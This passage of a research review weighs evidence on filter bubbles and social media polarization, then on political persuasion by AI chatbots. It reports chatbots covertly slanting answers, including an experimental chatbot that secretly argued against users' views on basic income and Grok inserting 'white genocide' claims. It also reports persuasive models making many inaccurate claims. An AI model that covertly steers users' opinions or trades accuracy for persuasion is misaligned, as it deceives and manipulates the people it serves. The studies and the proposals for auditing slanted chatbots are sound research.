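| Switzerland | +6.8 | +0.4 |
| Britain | −2.0 | −0.1 |
| Germany | −4.6 | −2.4 |

The later trend is higher than the earlier one in every country except Switzerland. This is roughly what we would expect if a common cause appeared around then, and the internet is an obvious candidate. But most of the later trends are based on three to seven surveys, and the change between periods is statistically significant only in the United States and Sweden. All these countries also went through other events after 2000, including a financial crisis. Boxell and colleagues warn that twelve countries are too few for firm conclusions about causes.

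Cunningham argues that polarization did not rise similarly abroad, which he gives as one reason to doubt that social media caused most American polarization. On these figures, this is his weakest reason. He also points out that American polarization had been growing for twenty years before social media existed. This is hard to dispute, although polarization has since grown about three times as fast.

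### Places that got the internet at different times

A better comparison uses places that got a technology at different times. Suppose that 40% of people in one town call themselves liberal before mobile internet arrives and 44% do so afterwards, while in a similar town that is still waiting the share rises from 38% to 40%. Researchers subtract one change from the other:

effect = (44 − 40) − (40 − 38) = 2 percentage points

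This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that without the new technology both towns would have changed by the same amount. It captures influence between neighbours, because nearly everyone in the first town gets access at about the same time. It misses effects that reach both towns, such as a change in how national politicians talk.

Facebook's launch was unusually well suited to studying group-wide effects, because the site opened at one American college after another and at first connected only students at the same college. *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, explains that researchers could therefore compare whole campuses and include the effects that students had on each other. The researchers studied mental health, and no equivalent study exists for polarization, partly because Facebook spread so quickly.

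The closest evidence of a society-wide effect on politics comes from the spread of 3G, the first mobile networks that made browsing on a phone practical. *Mobile Internet and Political Polarization* (Melnikov, 2023) combined coverage maps with surveys of 1.77 million Americans in 31,499 postal areas between 2008 and 2017. After 3G arrived, Democratic voters described themselves as more liberal and Republican voters as more conservative, and the two groups also moved apart on abortion, immigration and health insurance.

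Melnikov tested the main assumption in several ways. Views did not start to change before 3G arrived, and older 2G networks, which carried calls and texts but not web browsing, had no effect. The results also held up when he used differences in coverage caused by lightning, which damages equipment and slows the building of networks. Those differences are close to random if lightning has no other connection with political change.

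These results are more secure for Democrats than for Republicans. When Melnikov followed Democratic and swing counties year by year, their residents moved left after 3G arrived, and the shift grew over time, as it might if effects accumulate. Residents of Republican counties did not shift at first and later became more liberal, which he attributes to a stronger response among the Democrats and independents living there. When he separated individuals by party, Republicans did move right, but he warns that 3G may also have changed which party people identified with.

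He also found that 3G made residents more conservative in Republican areas where many people had visited misinformation sites. People in neighbouring areas became more liberal, possibly as a backlash. If so, influence between people can partly cancel an effect as well as multiply it.

Lelkes, Sood and Iyengar (2017), in *The Hostile Audience*, studied hostility between parties more directly. American states had different laws on laying cables, which affected how easily people could get broadband. Using these differences, they concluded that broadband access worsened existing partisan tensions. This conclusion depends on the assumption that the laws had no other connection with partisan feeling.

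Evidence from other countries suggests that mobile internet has real political effects, but not always polarizing or harmful ones. In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2020) used surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries and found that 3G reduced approval of governments, but only where the internet was uncensored. Perceptions of corruption also rose more in places with 3G after real scandals such as the Panama Papers, and losing confidence in a corrupt government is not necessarily damage to democracy. Across 82,094 European municipalities, *Mobile Internet and the Rise of Communitarian Politics* links 3G to more votes for nationalist parties that campaign against outsiders.

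These studies are the best evidence that something online changed politics on a large scale. But mobile internet brought news sites, videos, group chats and misinformation along with personalised feeds, and none of the studies isolates the effect of ranking. They therefore support a claim about the internet more than Pariser's claim about algorithms.

### Simulated societies

In a simulation, researchers can remove the algorithm from an entire society and start again. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) simulated a social network of 500 users. A language model played each user, with an age, income, religion and party taken from a real American survey respondent. Over 10,000 steps, the users wrote posts about news stories, reposted other users' posts and chose whom to follow.

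The users sorted themselves by party. Larooij and Törnberg measured this with an index that compares *E*, the number of follows between political groups, with *I*, the number within them:

E–I index = (*E* − *I*) / (*E* + *I*)

It averaged −0.84, meaning about 92% of follows stayed within a group. Larooij and Törnberg conclude that social media's problems can arise without recommendation algorithms. But their basic version included a simple one, which filled half of each user's timeline with strangers' posts, favoring those with many reposts. A version that showed strangers' posts in chronological order provides better evidence. Follows remained just as partisan, while attention spread much more evenly among users. In another version, showing users more posts from the other party changed little.

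In this model, users' choices are enough to produce echo chambers, and ranking mainly determines who becomes famous. Whether that applies to real people depends on whether a language model playing a Republican chooses whom to follow as a real Republican would. It might well exaggerate the influence of party, because the prompt gives it a short biography in which party stands out, whereas real people also follow relatives and football clubs. Larooij and Törnberg, who treat their findings as a starting point, got similar results with two other language models, but those could share the same bias. The simulation also measured only who followed whom, not whether anyone's attitudes changed.

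### What would count against the claim

If experiments on individuals would find small effects whether or not social media is dividing a country, their results can neither support nor refute the claim that it is. Anyone who makes the claim needs to name some other observation that would turn out differently if it were false. Bak-Coleman and colleagues sensibly recommend combining experiments, population data and models, and trusting conclusions that hold up under different assumptions. But they say far more about why null results might mislead than about what results would persuade them that social media is not to blame.

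The age comparison counts against social media as the main cause unless spillover from young to old is very large, and researchers could look for spillover that large. They could assign whole friendship networks, towns or online communities to one feed or another, so that people get the same feed as their friends. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that companies have long tested their own products this way, and that researchers have already run experiments on whole Reddit communities and municipalities. A trial of social media use among British teenagers is also assigning groups instead of individuals.

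Such trials need many more people, because people in the same town resemble one another and each adds less information. Suppose researchers randomise 200 towns and survey 500 people in each, and 2% of the variation in attitudes lies between towns:

effective sample = 100,000 / (1 + 499 × 0.02) ≈ 9,100

By the formula used earlier for Meta's experiments, two groups of about 4,550 could reliably detect an effect of 0.06 SD. Cunningham's guess at the total effect of social media was 0.3 to 0.6 SD. If even a quarter of that came from current feeds and influence within towns, and changed during the trial, the researchers would probably detect it. A null result would rule out a good deal, but not effects that had already become permanent, so the trial should ideally include places or age groups that are new to a platform. A company could create such conditions by introducing a new product to regions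 in random order, and it could let outsiders register their predictions beforehand.

A trial that compares towns would not detect an effect that works through national politics, because voters in every town hear the same national politicians, whatever feed they have. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite a study that found a 23% increase in incivility among American politicians on Twitter and attributed it partly to the approval their rude tweets received. To detect such an effect on politics, researchers would have to compare countries, or check whether politicians become ruder after joining a platform and more polite when it stops rewarding rudeness.

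## Reviews of the same studies that reach different verdicts

Three reviews use Flaxman and colleagues' analysis of browsing records from 2013 in different ways. *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation* (2022), from the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, counts it as evidence that search engines and social media lead people to more varied news. *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites it as an example of a method that detects echo chambers. *Should we worry about filter bubbles?* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, Trilling and colleagues, 2016) mentions both more division and more contact with opposing views. The study did find both, so none of the reviews misread it. Much of their disagreement arises because the reviewers were asking different questions.

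### Counting studies for and against

Hartmann and colleagues searched for papers about social media that had "echo chamber" or "filter bubble" in the title or abstract. They kept 129 of the 1,706 results. By their count, 76 studies (59%) support the existence of echo chambers, 27 have mixed results and 26 find little or no support.

The tally of studies that do and don't find echo chambers depends heavily on which kinds of study it includes. In 85 of the studies, researchers analysed large sets of platform data, usually as a network. They downloaded records of who follows or retweets whom, used software to find clusters of users with more links inside the cluster than outside it, and checked whether the members of each cluster had similar views. Studies of this kind usually find echo chambers. Another 20 were surveys, which mostly asked people about all the news they get, including television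 and newspapers, and usually didn't find echo chambers. An earlier review of 55 studies by Terren and Borge found the same split. Network studies probably outnumber surveys so heavily because Twitter used to give academics free access to its data.

Both methods have weaknesses. Network data over-represent the most active users and leave out what people see elsewhere. Surveys depend on memory, and people like to say they listen to the other side. Results can also depend on which interactions are studied. On the Chinese platform Weibo, one team found that reposting pushed users apart while commenting brought them closer to agreement.

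The review by Hartmann and colleagues is a poor guide to what experiments have found. It includes only ten experiments, some of which are audits with automated accounts. They write in one place that most experiments find echo chambers, and in another that experiments tend to give mixed results.

Hartmann and colleagues' more useful finding is that studies from the United States and Britain support the echo chamber idea more often than studies from Germany, France or the Netherlands. They suggest that divided societies may produce divided networks, the reverse of the usual explanation.

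They also use "echo chamber" to include filter bubbles, so the 76 supporting studies are mostly evidence that people with similar views connect with one another, which few sceptics deny. The studies provide much less evidence about the algorithms Pariser warned about.

The Reuters Institute defines an echo chamber more strictly, as an enclosed media space that amplifies messages and shields them from rebuttal, so data from a single platform can't show that one exists. By that definition, it estimates that 6 to 8% of people in Britain are in a politically partisan echo chamber for online news. In a survey of seven countries, only the United States had more than 10% who relied entirely on partisan sources. In all seven, more people didn't regularly read any online news than relied entirely on partisan sources.

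The Reuters Institute also found "no support for the filter bubble hypothesis", because people who use search engines and social media generally get slightly more varied news. This conclusion goes a little further than the evidence. The typical British internet user gets news from one online source a week, so a couple of unfamiliar articles on Facebook are enough to make their news more varied. But the same person might have seen even more variety in an unranked feed, so measuring the effect of ranking requires comparing ranked and unranked feeds.

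### One user, five measurements

Researchers who study filter bubbles specifically don't agree on what to measure either. Michiels, Leysen and colleagues (2022), in *What Are Filter Bubbles Really?*, blamed this on the vagueness of Pariser's claim, as Bruns had. In *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?*, Albert, Leysen and colleagues (2026), including some of the same researchers, examined how 40 studies had looked for a filter bubble and found that the term covered three different phenomena. Some studies looked for the bubble in what the system recommends, some in what people click on or watch, and others in what people come to prefer.

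Albert and colleagues chose the 40 papers to cover as many approaches as possible, so the sample doesn't show which approach is most common. They also excluded papers that mainly studied the consequences of a presumed bubble. Still, the approaches differ enough that the same person could count as inside a bubble under one and outside it under another.

Maya, an invented Labour supporter, follows 40 political accounts on X, 36 on the left and 4 on the right. The E–I index used in Larooij and Törnberg's simulation runs from −1 (all links within the group) to 1 (all links outside it). Maya scores (4 − 36) / 40 = −0.8. X's algorithm also shows her posts from accounts she doesn't follow, and she watches the BBC news most evenings.

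| Question | Maya's result | In a bubble? |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does she follow? | E–I index of −0.8 | Yes |
| What does she open? | 9 of the 10 political links she opened last week were from the left | Yes |
| What does the ranking show her? | 25% of political posts are from the right, compared with 20% in her chronological feed | No |
| Has her feed narrowed over time? | The share from the right was also 25% a year ago | No |
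| Does all her news come from one side? | No, because of the BBC | No |

A network study would classify Maya as being in an echo chamber, but a survey of her whole news diet would not. Even the network study's result depends on a cut-off that researchers have to choose, because nobody has established how negative the index must be to indicate an echo chamber.

The fourth question follows a 2022 definition by Leysen and colleagues, under which a person is in a filter bubble if the system's recommendations to them have become less varied in any respect. Maya's brother is then in a bubble if his feed used to cover ten hobbies and now shows only football, even if he never sees a political post. Someone whose feed has been completely one-sided from the first day is not in a bubble, because the feed has not become less varied.

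The third question matters most for Pariser's claim because it compares what Maya sees with and without the ranking. Her follows and clicks would look much the same if she had chosen them herself.

### Retire the metaphor, or test it better?

Bruns wants researchers and everyone else to stop using both metaphors. In a later chapter, also called *Filter Bubble*, he argues that the most partisan people often know well what the other side says and read it to attack it. Visitors to a white supremacist site, for example, also frequently read the New York Times. If conspiracy theorists were sealed off, he adds, their theories about COVID-19 could not have spread so widely. He thinks the filter is in people's heads, and that the search for bubbles has distracted researchers and governments from abuse, hate speech and the social causes of division.

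This is a good argument against the claim that people are completely isolated, which those who say "bubble" often imply, but a weaker one against the claim that a feed merely leans one way. Bruns also calls it "wholly wrong" to blame ranking systems for fragmenting society, and names populist politicians, inequality and poor civic education as likelier causes. He doesn't put those causes through the tests he expects the filter bubble to pass. The recent experiments on X, in which hostile posts and the algorithmic feed both changed some people's views, also make "wholly" hard to defend.

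In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) review research on false and extremist content and argue, more narrowly, that public debate exaggerates how much of it the average person sees, how far algorithms are responsible, and how much social media causes wider problems such as polarization. Nyhan also led Meta's experiment on like-minded sources, so he was partly reviewing his own work.

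Much of Budak and colleagues' case is that figures on exposure are reported without the totals needed to interpret them. Facebook reported that posts by Russian trolls reached as many as 126 million Americans before the 2016 election. Newspapers widely repeated the number, but few mentioned that these posts made up 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds. Americans guess that 65% of the news they see on social media is misinformation. On Twitter during the 2016 campaign, untrustworthy sources accounted for 6.7% of the political links people saw, and 1% of users accounted for 80% of the exposure to dubious sites. They conclude that platforms should answer for what they show to this small group, and that researchers should measure its exposure as well as the average user's.

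A small share of the feed doesn't guarantee a small effect, though. Facebook's 2010 election message was a single item shown on one day, and it still raised turnout. Not everyone accepts the overall judgement, either. During the 2024 presidential campaign, Scientific American described a "vigorous debate" among researchers and cited the claim, in a Nature commentary, that online misinformation is a bigger threat to democracy than people think.

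Bak-Coleman and colleagues complain that people read too much into small experimental effects. This criticism hardly applies to the Reuters Institute's review, which relied mostly on surveys and browsing records. It applies more to Budak and colleagues, who call field experiments the best way to estimate what social media causes. But they also write that the total effect of social media on society is "probably unanswerable", as it is for television. If so, they can fairly say that nobody has demonstrated massive harm, but not that the harm is small, and they don't claim to have proved social media harmless.

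Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"*, would also drop the old terms, but so that researchers can test the underlying worry properly. They propose measuring what people engage with, what the system shows them and what they think, each in the same way from study to study. A harmful loop exists only if what people engage with changes what the system shows them, what it shows them changes what they think, and what they think changes what they engage with.

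Suppose researchers suspect a video site of pushing people towards violent extremism. They could score every video for extremity and survey users about their sympathy for violence. In one experiment, a browser extension would play extreme videos in the background to see whether the site then recommends more of them. In another, the researchers would add such videos to people's recommendations and see whether their views change. Separate studies have found each of these effects in at least some settings, though the effects were usually weak. The studies used such different measures that their results can't be combined to show a feedback loop. The second experiment also has an ethical problem, because it could make participants more sympathetic to violence.

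### Why the belief outlived the early doubts

Doubts about the filter bubble are nearly as old as the claim. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues concluded in a review published in March 2016, less than three months before the Brexit referendum, that no empirical evidence justified strong worries. They also pointed out that one-sided media are much older than algorithms. For much of the twentieth century, a Dutch Catholic might well have read a Catholic newspaper, listened to Catholic radio and played for a Catholic sports club.

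But they were mostly reporting an absence of studies. They knew of no comprehensive research on the effects of algorithmic personalisation, and they were reassured partly because the technology didn't work very well. They noted that people clicked on only 0.1 to 0.5% of targeted adverts, but admitted that people might just dislike adverts. They warned that problems could arise if personalisation improved and became people's main source of news. Recommendation systems have improved a great deal since then, so their verdict is a poor guide to TikTok today.

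The belief in filter bubbles survived partly because the metaphor is easy to picture. Bruns points out that it is a strange choice, because a soap bubble is transparent and soon bursts. But the two-word term is easier to repeat than the objections, which take several pages to explain.

The claim was also too vague to be disproved. Albert and colleagues show that Pariser used the term for several different worries, including self-indoctrination, fewer chance discoveries and content dominated by sex, power and gossip. Evidence against one of these does not refute the others. In 2018 several teams found that people with different politics got largely the same search results, but this did little to weaken the belief, because people had already shifted it to social media.

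Polarization and social media use were rising in the United States at the same time. People wanted an explanation, and the filter bubble offered one that blamed a few unpopular companies and suggested a technical fix. Bruns calls it a convenient excuse for ignoring harder problems. Concern about polarization may also have made it slightly worse. The Reuters Institute cites an experiment in which news coverage of polarization made people think the country was more divided and contributed to their dislike of the other side.

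The filter bubble idea may also have best described the people who spread it. Bruns suggests that Pariser and Sunstein, who care deeply about politics, mistook their own experience online for everyone's. In a Pew survey before the 2016 election, only 23% of American Facebook users said that most people in their network shared their political beliefs. The share is presumably higher among journalists and campaigners.

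### The four steps in late 2026

The reviewers' verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because some concern different steps of the claim. None of the reviews covers the 2025 and 2026 experiments, which mainly provide evidence about the third step.

| Step | State of the evidence | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Difference: algorithms show people different things | True of social media and video feeds. Weak in Google Search, where location and wording matter more than politics. | How far current systems, especially TikTok's, respond to political views |
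| 2. Narrowing: this narrows what people see | Mostly unsupported for ranking, which changed the political balance little on Facebook and moderated heavy partisans' viewing on YouTube. People's own choices and networks narrow it more. | The effect of recommended friends, pages and groups |
| 3. Attitudes: the narrowing changes attitudes | Little or no average effect from one-sidedness over minutes or months. Hostile posts do have small effects, and X's algorithm moved some users to the right. | Effects of years of use, and effects on the most exposed 1% |
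| 4. Society: the changes add up to harm | Unproven. Polarization grew most among older Americans, who used social media least. Mobile internet did affect politics, but no study isolates the part played by ranking. | Whether effects spread between people or through politicians and the news media |

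## Survey experiments and a field experiment on persuasion by AI

The claim that AI chatbots manipulate political opinion can be stated in the same four steps as the filter bubble claim, with slightly different wording.

| Step | What the manipulation claim asserts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Difference | Companies train or instruct chatbots in ways that make their answers favour one side | Outside testers find balanced answers to disputed questions |
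| 2. Narrowing | This tilts the political information that people get in ordinary use | Users rarely have conversations in which the slant could appear |
| 3. Attitudes | Slanted answers change what people think or do | Researchers give some people slanted answers, at random, and their views stay close to everyone else's |
| 4. Society | The changes add up to harm to society, for example by deciding an election | Opinion moves no further in places where a slanted chatbot is popular than elsewhere |

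The first step has already happened at least once. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, give the example of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. In May 2025 it began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, so clumsily that people noticed at once. A slant that users don't notice would be more worrying, and most of the research is about how much such a slant, or an open attempt at persuasion, would change people's minds.

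### Persuasion inside a questionnaire

Nearly all the evidence comes from survey experiments, which randomly assign participants to a treatment within a questionnaire. Here the treatment is a conversation with a chatbot. The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 76,977 UK adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. Most then had a text conversation with one of 19 language models, which argued for a position the researchers had chosen, and everyone rated the statement again. The experiments covered 707 issues. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still get paid, but conversations averaged seven exchanges and nine minutes.

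The average version of the chatbot moved people by 9.4 points compared with a control group. One of the models, GPT-4o, was 41% more persuasive in conversation than when people read a 200-word message it had written.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring arguments to each person made chatbots only slightly more persuasive. Many people expect chatbots to persuade this way, much as Pariser expected feeds to tailor content. The researchers gave some models the participant's opinion and reasons, and in some versions also details such as age, gender and party. This personalisation added 0.4 points on average and never more than 1 point. Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them.

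Claims presented as facts made more difference. Models told to use information in their arguments moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be persuasive. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

The models were less accurate when they made more claims. Overall, 81% of their claims were accurate, but for one version of GPT-4o, 62% were accurate when it argued with information and 78% when it used other strategies. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and strategy, about 30% of claims were inaccurate. The errors probably result from making so many claims, because telling one model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive.

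Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) showed in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* that conversations with AI can also shift voters' preferences. Persuasion is not harmful in itself, however. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations.

### Expert persuaders, donations and petitions

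Ten points may sound less alarming if a good human campaigner could do the same. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) therefore compared newer models with laypeople, debaters and canvassers who were likely to be persuasive and could win up to £1,000 for succeeding. The laypeople had done best in a tournament of 1,154 contestants. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and had about eight paid hours to prepare. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm.

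| Human persuaders | Change in attitudes, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. This coaching did not significantly improve their results.

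AI's advantage came largely from writing a lot, quickly. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. So the advantage depends on people being willing to read long replies, and participants in a paid study are presumably more willing than people on their phones. The experiment also did not test how AI compares with canvassers talking to people face to face, which is how they usually work.

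The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. In the 2025 experiments, they had found that about 40% of the effect remained after one month.

Changing an answer on a questionnaire takes little effort, so it matters whether people also act. In the study of expert persuaders, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and canvassers by 7 pence. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. To count as having signed, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. A conversation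 with AI raised the share who did so by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

Giving people a lot of information was the chatbot's most effective way to change opinions but its least effective way to gain signatures. The effect on signing came mainly from people who already supported the cause, so an experiment that measures only attitudes could miss a chatbot's power to mobilise them.

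### Eight weeks with a slanted chatbot

In all these experiments, researchers paid participants to have a political conversation. Velez and colleagues wanted to know what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes and it favours one side without saying so. Answering that requires a field experiment, a randomised study of people using a product in ordinary life.

The researchers built a chatbot service with web search, voice and a phone app, and emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Of these, 4,423 enrolled. Participants first had about four weeks to get to know the service, and many brought over their preferences from the chatbot they already used. In August 2026 the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people had a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view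 of universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone with no conditions. It argued briefly, when a conversation offered a natural opening. The other 1,738 had the ordinary chatbot.

The researchers chose UBI to give persuasion a good chance of working. Few Americans have firm opinions about it, it has had supporters in both parties, and it is relevant to everyday conversations about jobs and money. AI companies also plausibly have an interest in it, since some people in the industry see it as an answer to job losses caused by AI.

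In the final survey, everyone answered three questions about UBI. Then 632 of the people who had used the ordinary chatbot were due to have one conversation, still within the survey, with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. The others chatted about autumn. The study could therefore compare covert persuasion in ordinary use with the usual kind of survey experiment.

| | Covert argument over eight weeks | One overt conversation |
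|---|---|---|
| Change in views of UBI | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.00 to 0.07 SD | 0.31 to 0.41 SD |
| Change on the five-point answer scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The covert effect was barely significant in the researchers' preregistered one-sided test for movement in the expected direction. Weekly surveys during the experiment found no significant effect and no sign that one was building up. The upper end of the interval is more useful, because it makes an average effect much above 0.07 SD unlikely.

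An effect of 0.034 SD is about as large as the one Allcott and colleagues found on affective polarization when they paid people to leave Facebook in 2020, although views of a policy and hostility towards a party are different outcomes. Hysteresis can't explain the small effect of the covert arguments, though, because Velez and colleagues added a new influence, whereas Meta's experiments removed an old one.

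### Reach and dose

Covert persuasion could have had a small effect because it reached few people (reach) or because it did little to those it reached (dose). The simplest calculation multiplies the two:

average effect = share of people reached × effect on each person reached

Over the eight weeks, 60% of people with the slanted chatbot had at least one conversation in which it mentioned UBI. If each of them had moved as much as people did after the overt conversation, the average effect would have been

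0.60 × 0.36 ≈ 0.22 SD

The actual effect was less than a sixth of that, so limited reach explains only part of the gap. The rest must come mostly from a weaker dose.

Velez and colleagues made a stricter version of this calculation, because the chatbot sometimes mentioned UBI without arguing its assigned side. The slanted chatbot raised the share of people who met such an argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 SD on each person reached, compared with 0.36 for the overt conversation. The tenfold difference between the two treatments is roughly a factor of two for how many people met the argument, multiplied by a factor of five for how much of it they got.

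Length explains only part of the fivefold difference in effect between the overt and covert conversations. The sentences that mentioned UBI came to about 54 words in a typical covert conversation and 212 in the overt one. But people who met any covert argument met it in 2.7 conversations on average, so they read perhaps 150 words in total, about 70% of the overt amount.

Timing probably matters too. People gave their opinions immediately after the overt conversation, whereas some had last seen a covert argument weeks earlier. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for UBI in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 SD, twice the overall figure. This is only a hint, because the researchers made the comparison after seeing the data, and people who talk about money the day before a survey may differ from others. If the overt effect faded as fast as effects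 did in the 2025 survey experiments, it would fall to about 0.14 SD after a month, and the advantage of one overt conversation would be much less than tenfold.

Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later that could have settled this, but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. That's a pity, because how long the overt effect lasted was just as important for the comparison.

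An earlier test on the same service suggests that covert persuasion can be fairly effective. For about a week in July, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which covertly defended social media's effects on mental health to some and gave others a balanced account. The difference in attitudes between the two groups was 0.17 SD at the time and 0.10 SD three weeks later, and had almost disappeared by the end of September. The topic was different, and the researchers had not registered this test in advance. But the result fits the idea that the chatbot has little effect when it mentions UBI in passing during a conversation about something else, and is more persuasive on the subject the user came to discuss.

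Velez and colleagues also found that people whose earlier conversations offered more openings for UBI were no more persuaded, although the third with the most openings encountered more than twice as many covert arguments as the third with the fewest (1.9 against 0.8). They take this as a sign that more exposure would not have increased persuasion, but the test was too weak to establish that. If every covert argument had the same effect, the top third should have moved only about 0.03 SD more than the bottom third, a difference the study could easily have missed.

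### What the field experiment left out

The experiment covered one issue that few people care about. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on divisive issues and in prominent elections, because people's opinions are firmer. That seems right for a single policy, but a company could also lean slightly left or right on hundreds of topics. It would then have far more opportunities to persuade people, though outsiders would also have far more chances to spot the pattern.

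Payment probably made covert persuasion look more effective than it would be in ordinary life. The researchers paid people $4 for every week in which they held at least ten conversations. Even so, only a third of the group had come across UBI after five weeks. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news summary and suggested economic topics on the home page, which nearly doubled that share in three weeks. They estimate that reaching as many people without those additions would have taken another 11 weeks.

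Payment also kept people from leaving. Participants with the slanted chatbot sent about as many messages as everyone else during the study, but they were more likely to find it biased (by 0.12 SD) and less inclined to keep using it afterward (by 0.11 SD). A company that slanted its chatbot might lose some customers, and more if it slanted the chatbot further.

Other features of the study probably made covert persuasion look weaker than it could be. The researchers deliberately kept the chatbot's arguments restrained and changed only its instructions, whereas a company could also train a model to persuade. Participants had consented to a study that might expose them to persuasive information, which could have put them on their guard. The researchers measured only opinions, so the study can't show whether a slanted chatbot would get people who already agree with it to vote, donate or sign something.

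The study's largest gap is that it did not test people who ask a chatbot for political advice. Someone who wants help choosing between two candidates raises the subject, expects an argument and probably reads the whole answer, so their situation is closer to the overt conversation than to the covert one.

### How often people discuss politics with chatbots

The two available kinds of figure give rather different impressions of how much people use chatbots for politics. Counts of conversations make it look rare. Velez and colleagues report that Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, analysed 250,000 American conversations from the last week of September 2026.

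| Subject | Share of conversations with Claude |
|---|---|
| Politics, public policy or social issues in general | 5.75% |
| Elections or voting | 0.51% |
| Requests for a voting recommendation | 0.01% |

On the researchers' own service, about 0.7% of conversations concerned the midterm elections. Abortion came up in 0.04%, immigration in 0.3% and the war in Iran in 0.7%.

Surveys, which count people, give higher figures. In late September 2026, AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, polled 2,140 American adults. It found that 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot, and 10% had done so or planned to do so to decide whom to vote for (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In an October Pew survey, 8% used chatbots for information about the elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few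 Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). Pew's figure may be lower because AP-NORC asked about AI in general and included people who only planned to use it. Outside elections, Pew Research Center (2026) found in February that 13% of adults got news from chatbots.

The two kinds of figures are compatible. Suppose each user has 200 conversations with a chatbot during a campaign, and one user in ten asks once how to vote. Then only 0.05% of conversations are requests for voting advice, yet a tenth of users have received some. Anthropic's 0.01% covers a single week, more than a month before the election, so it could easily understate how many people ask at some point. *Voters are increasingly using AI chatbots to fact-check and compare candidates* (Javaid, 2026) describes voters who asked AI to research their ballot and even to help them decide.

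These people could matter more than everyone whom a covert campaign reaches in passing. If 10% of voters asked for advice, and every one of them got a one-sided answer as effective as the overt conversation about UBI, the result would move by

0.10 × 21 ≈ 2 percentage points

That is twice the estimated effect of covert persuasion on the hypothetical UBI vote, and it is close to a worst case. The real effect would almost certainly be smaller, because every chatbot would have to favour the same side and voters know far more about parties and candidates than about UBI. Nobody has run an experiment to measure how much smaller. It would have to recruit people who already ask chatbots how to vote and randomise the advice they get, which would be hard to justify in a real election. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots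 sometimes get voting facts wrong, which can mislead these voters even when nobody is trying to persuade them.

### Telling people what the chatbot is for

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system. The week before the rule took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether labelling a chatbot as AI protects people from persuasion. They had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. They chose these policies because earlier participants had been easily persuaded on them. Everyone talked to the same chatbot, and only the notice on the screen differed.

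| Notice | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| A label saying that the content was AI-generated | 13.1 |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's persuasive purpose and instructions | 6.3 |

The label made practically no difference. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used an equivalence test, the method Halsey recommends for this situation, and ruled out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. This is probably because at least 98% of people knew they were talking to an AI even without the label.

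A notice stating the purpose of the conversation halved the effect. People who saw the notice argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative. They also thought worse of the campaign's methods and favoured stronger penalties for it, so campaigns have a reason to avoid such a notice unless the law requires one. The experiment can't show how well the notice would work after people had seen it many times, or how many would close the chat.

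This remedy suits open campaigning better than covert steering, because a company that secretly slants its chatbot won't announce it. But as Velez and colleagues point out, covert persuasion has to appear in the chatbot's answers, so auditors could ask it the same questions every month and watch for a change. A slant that appears only in some users' conversations, as it did in Velez and colleagues' experiment, would be harder to catch. Auditors would need accounts with different political histories, like the ones researchers have used on YouTube and TikTok.

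## Case reports, usage records and trials on emotional dependence on chatbots

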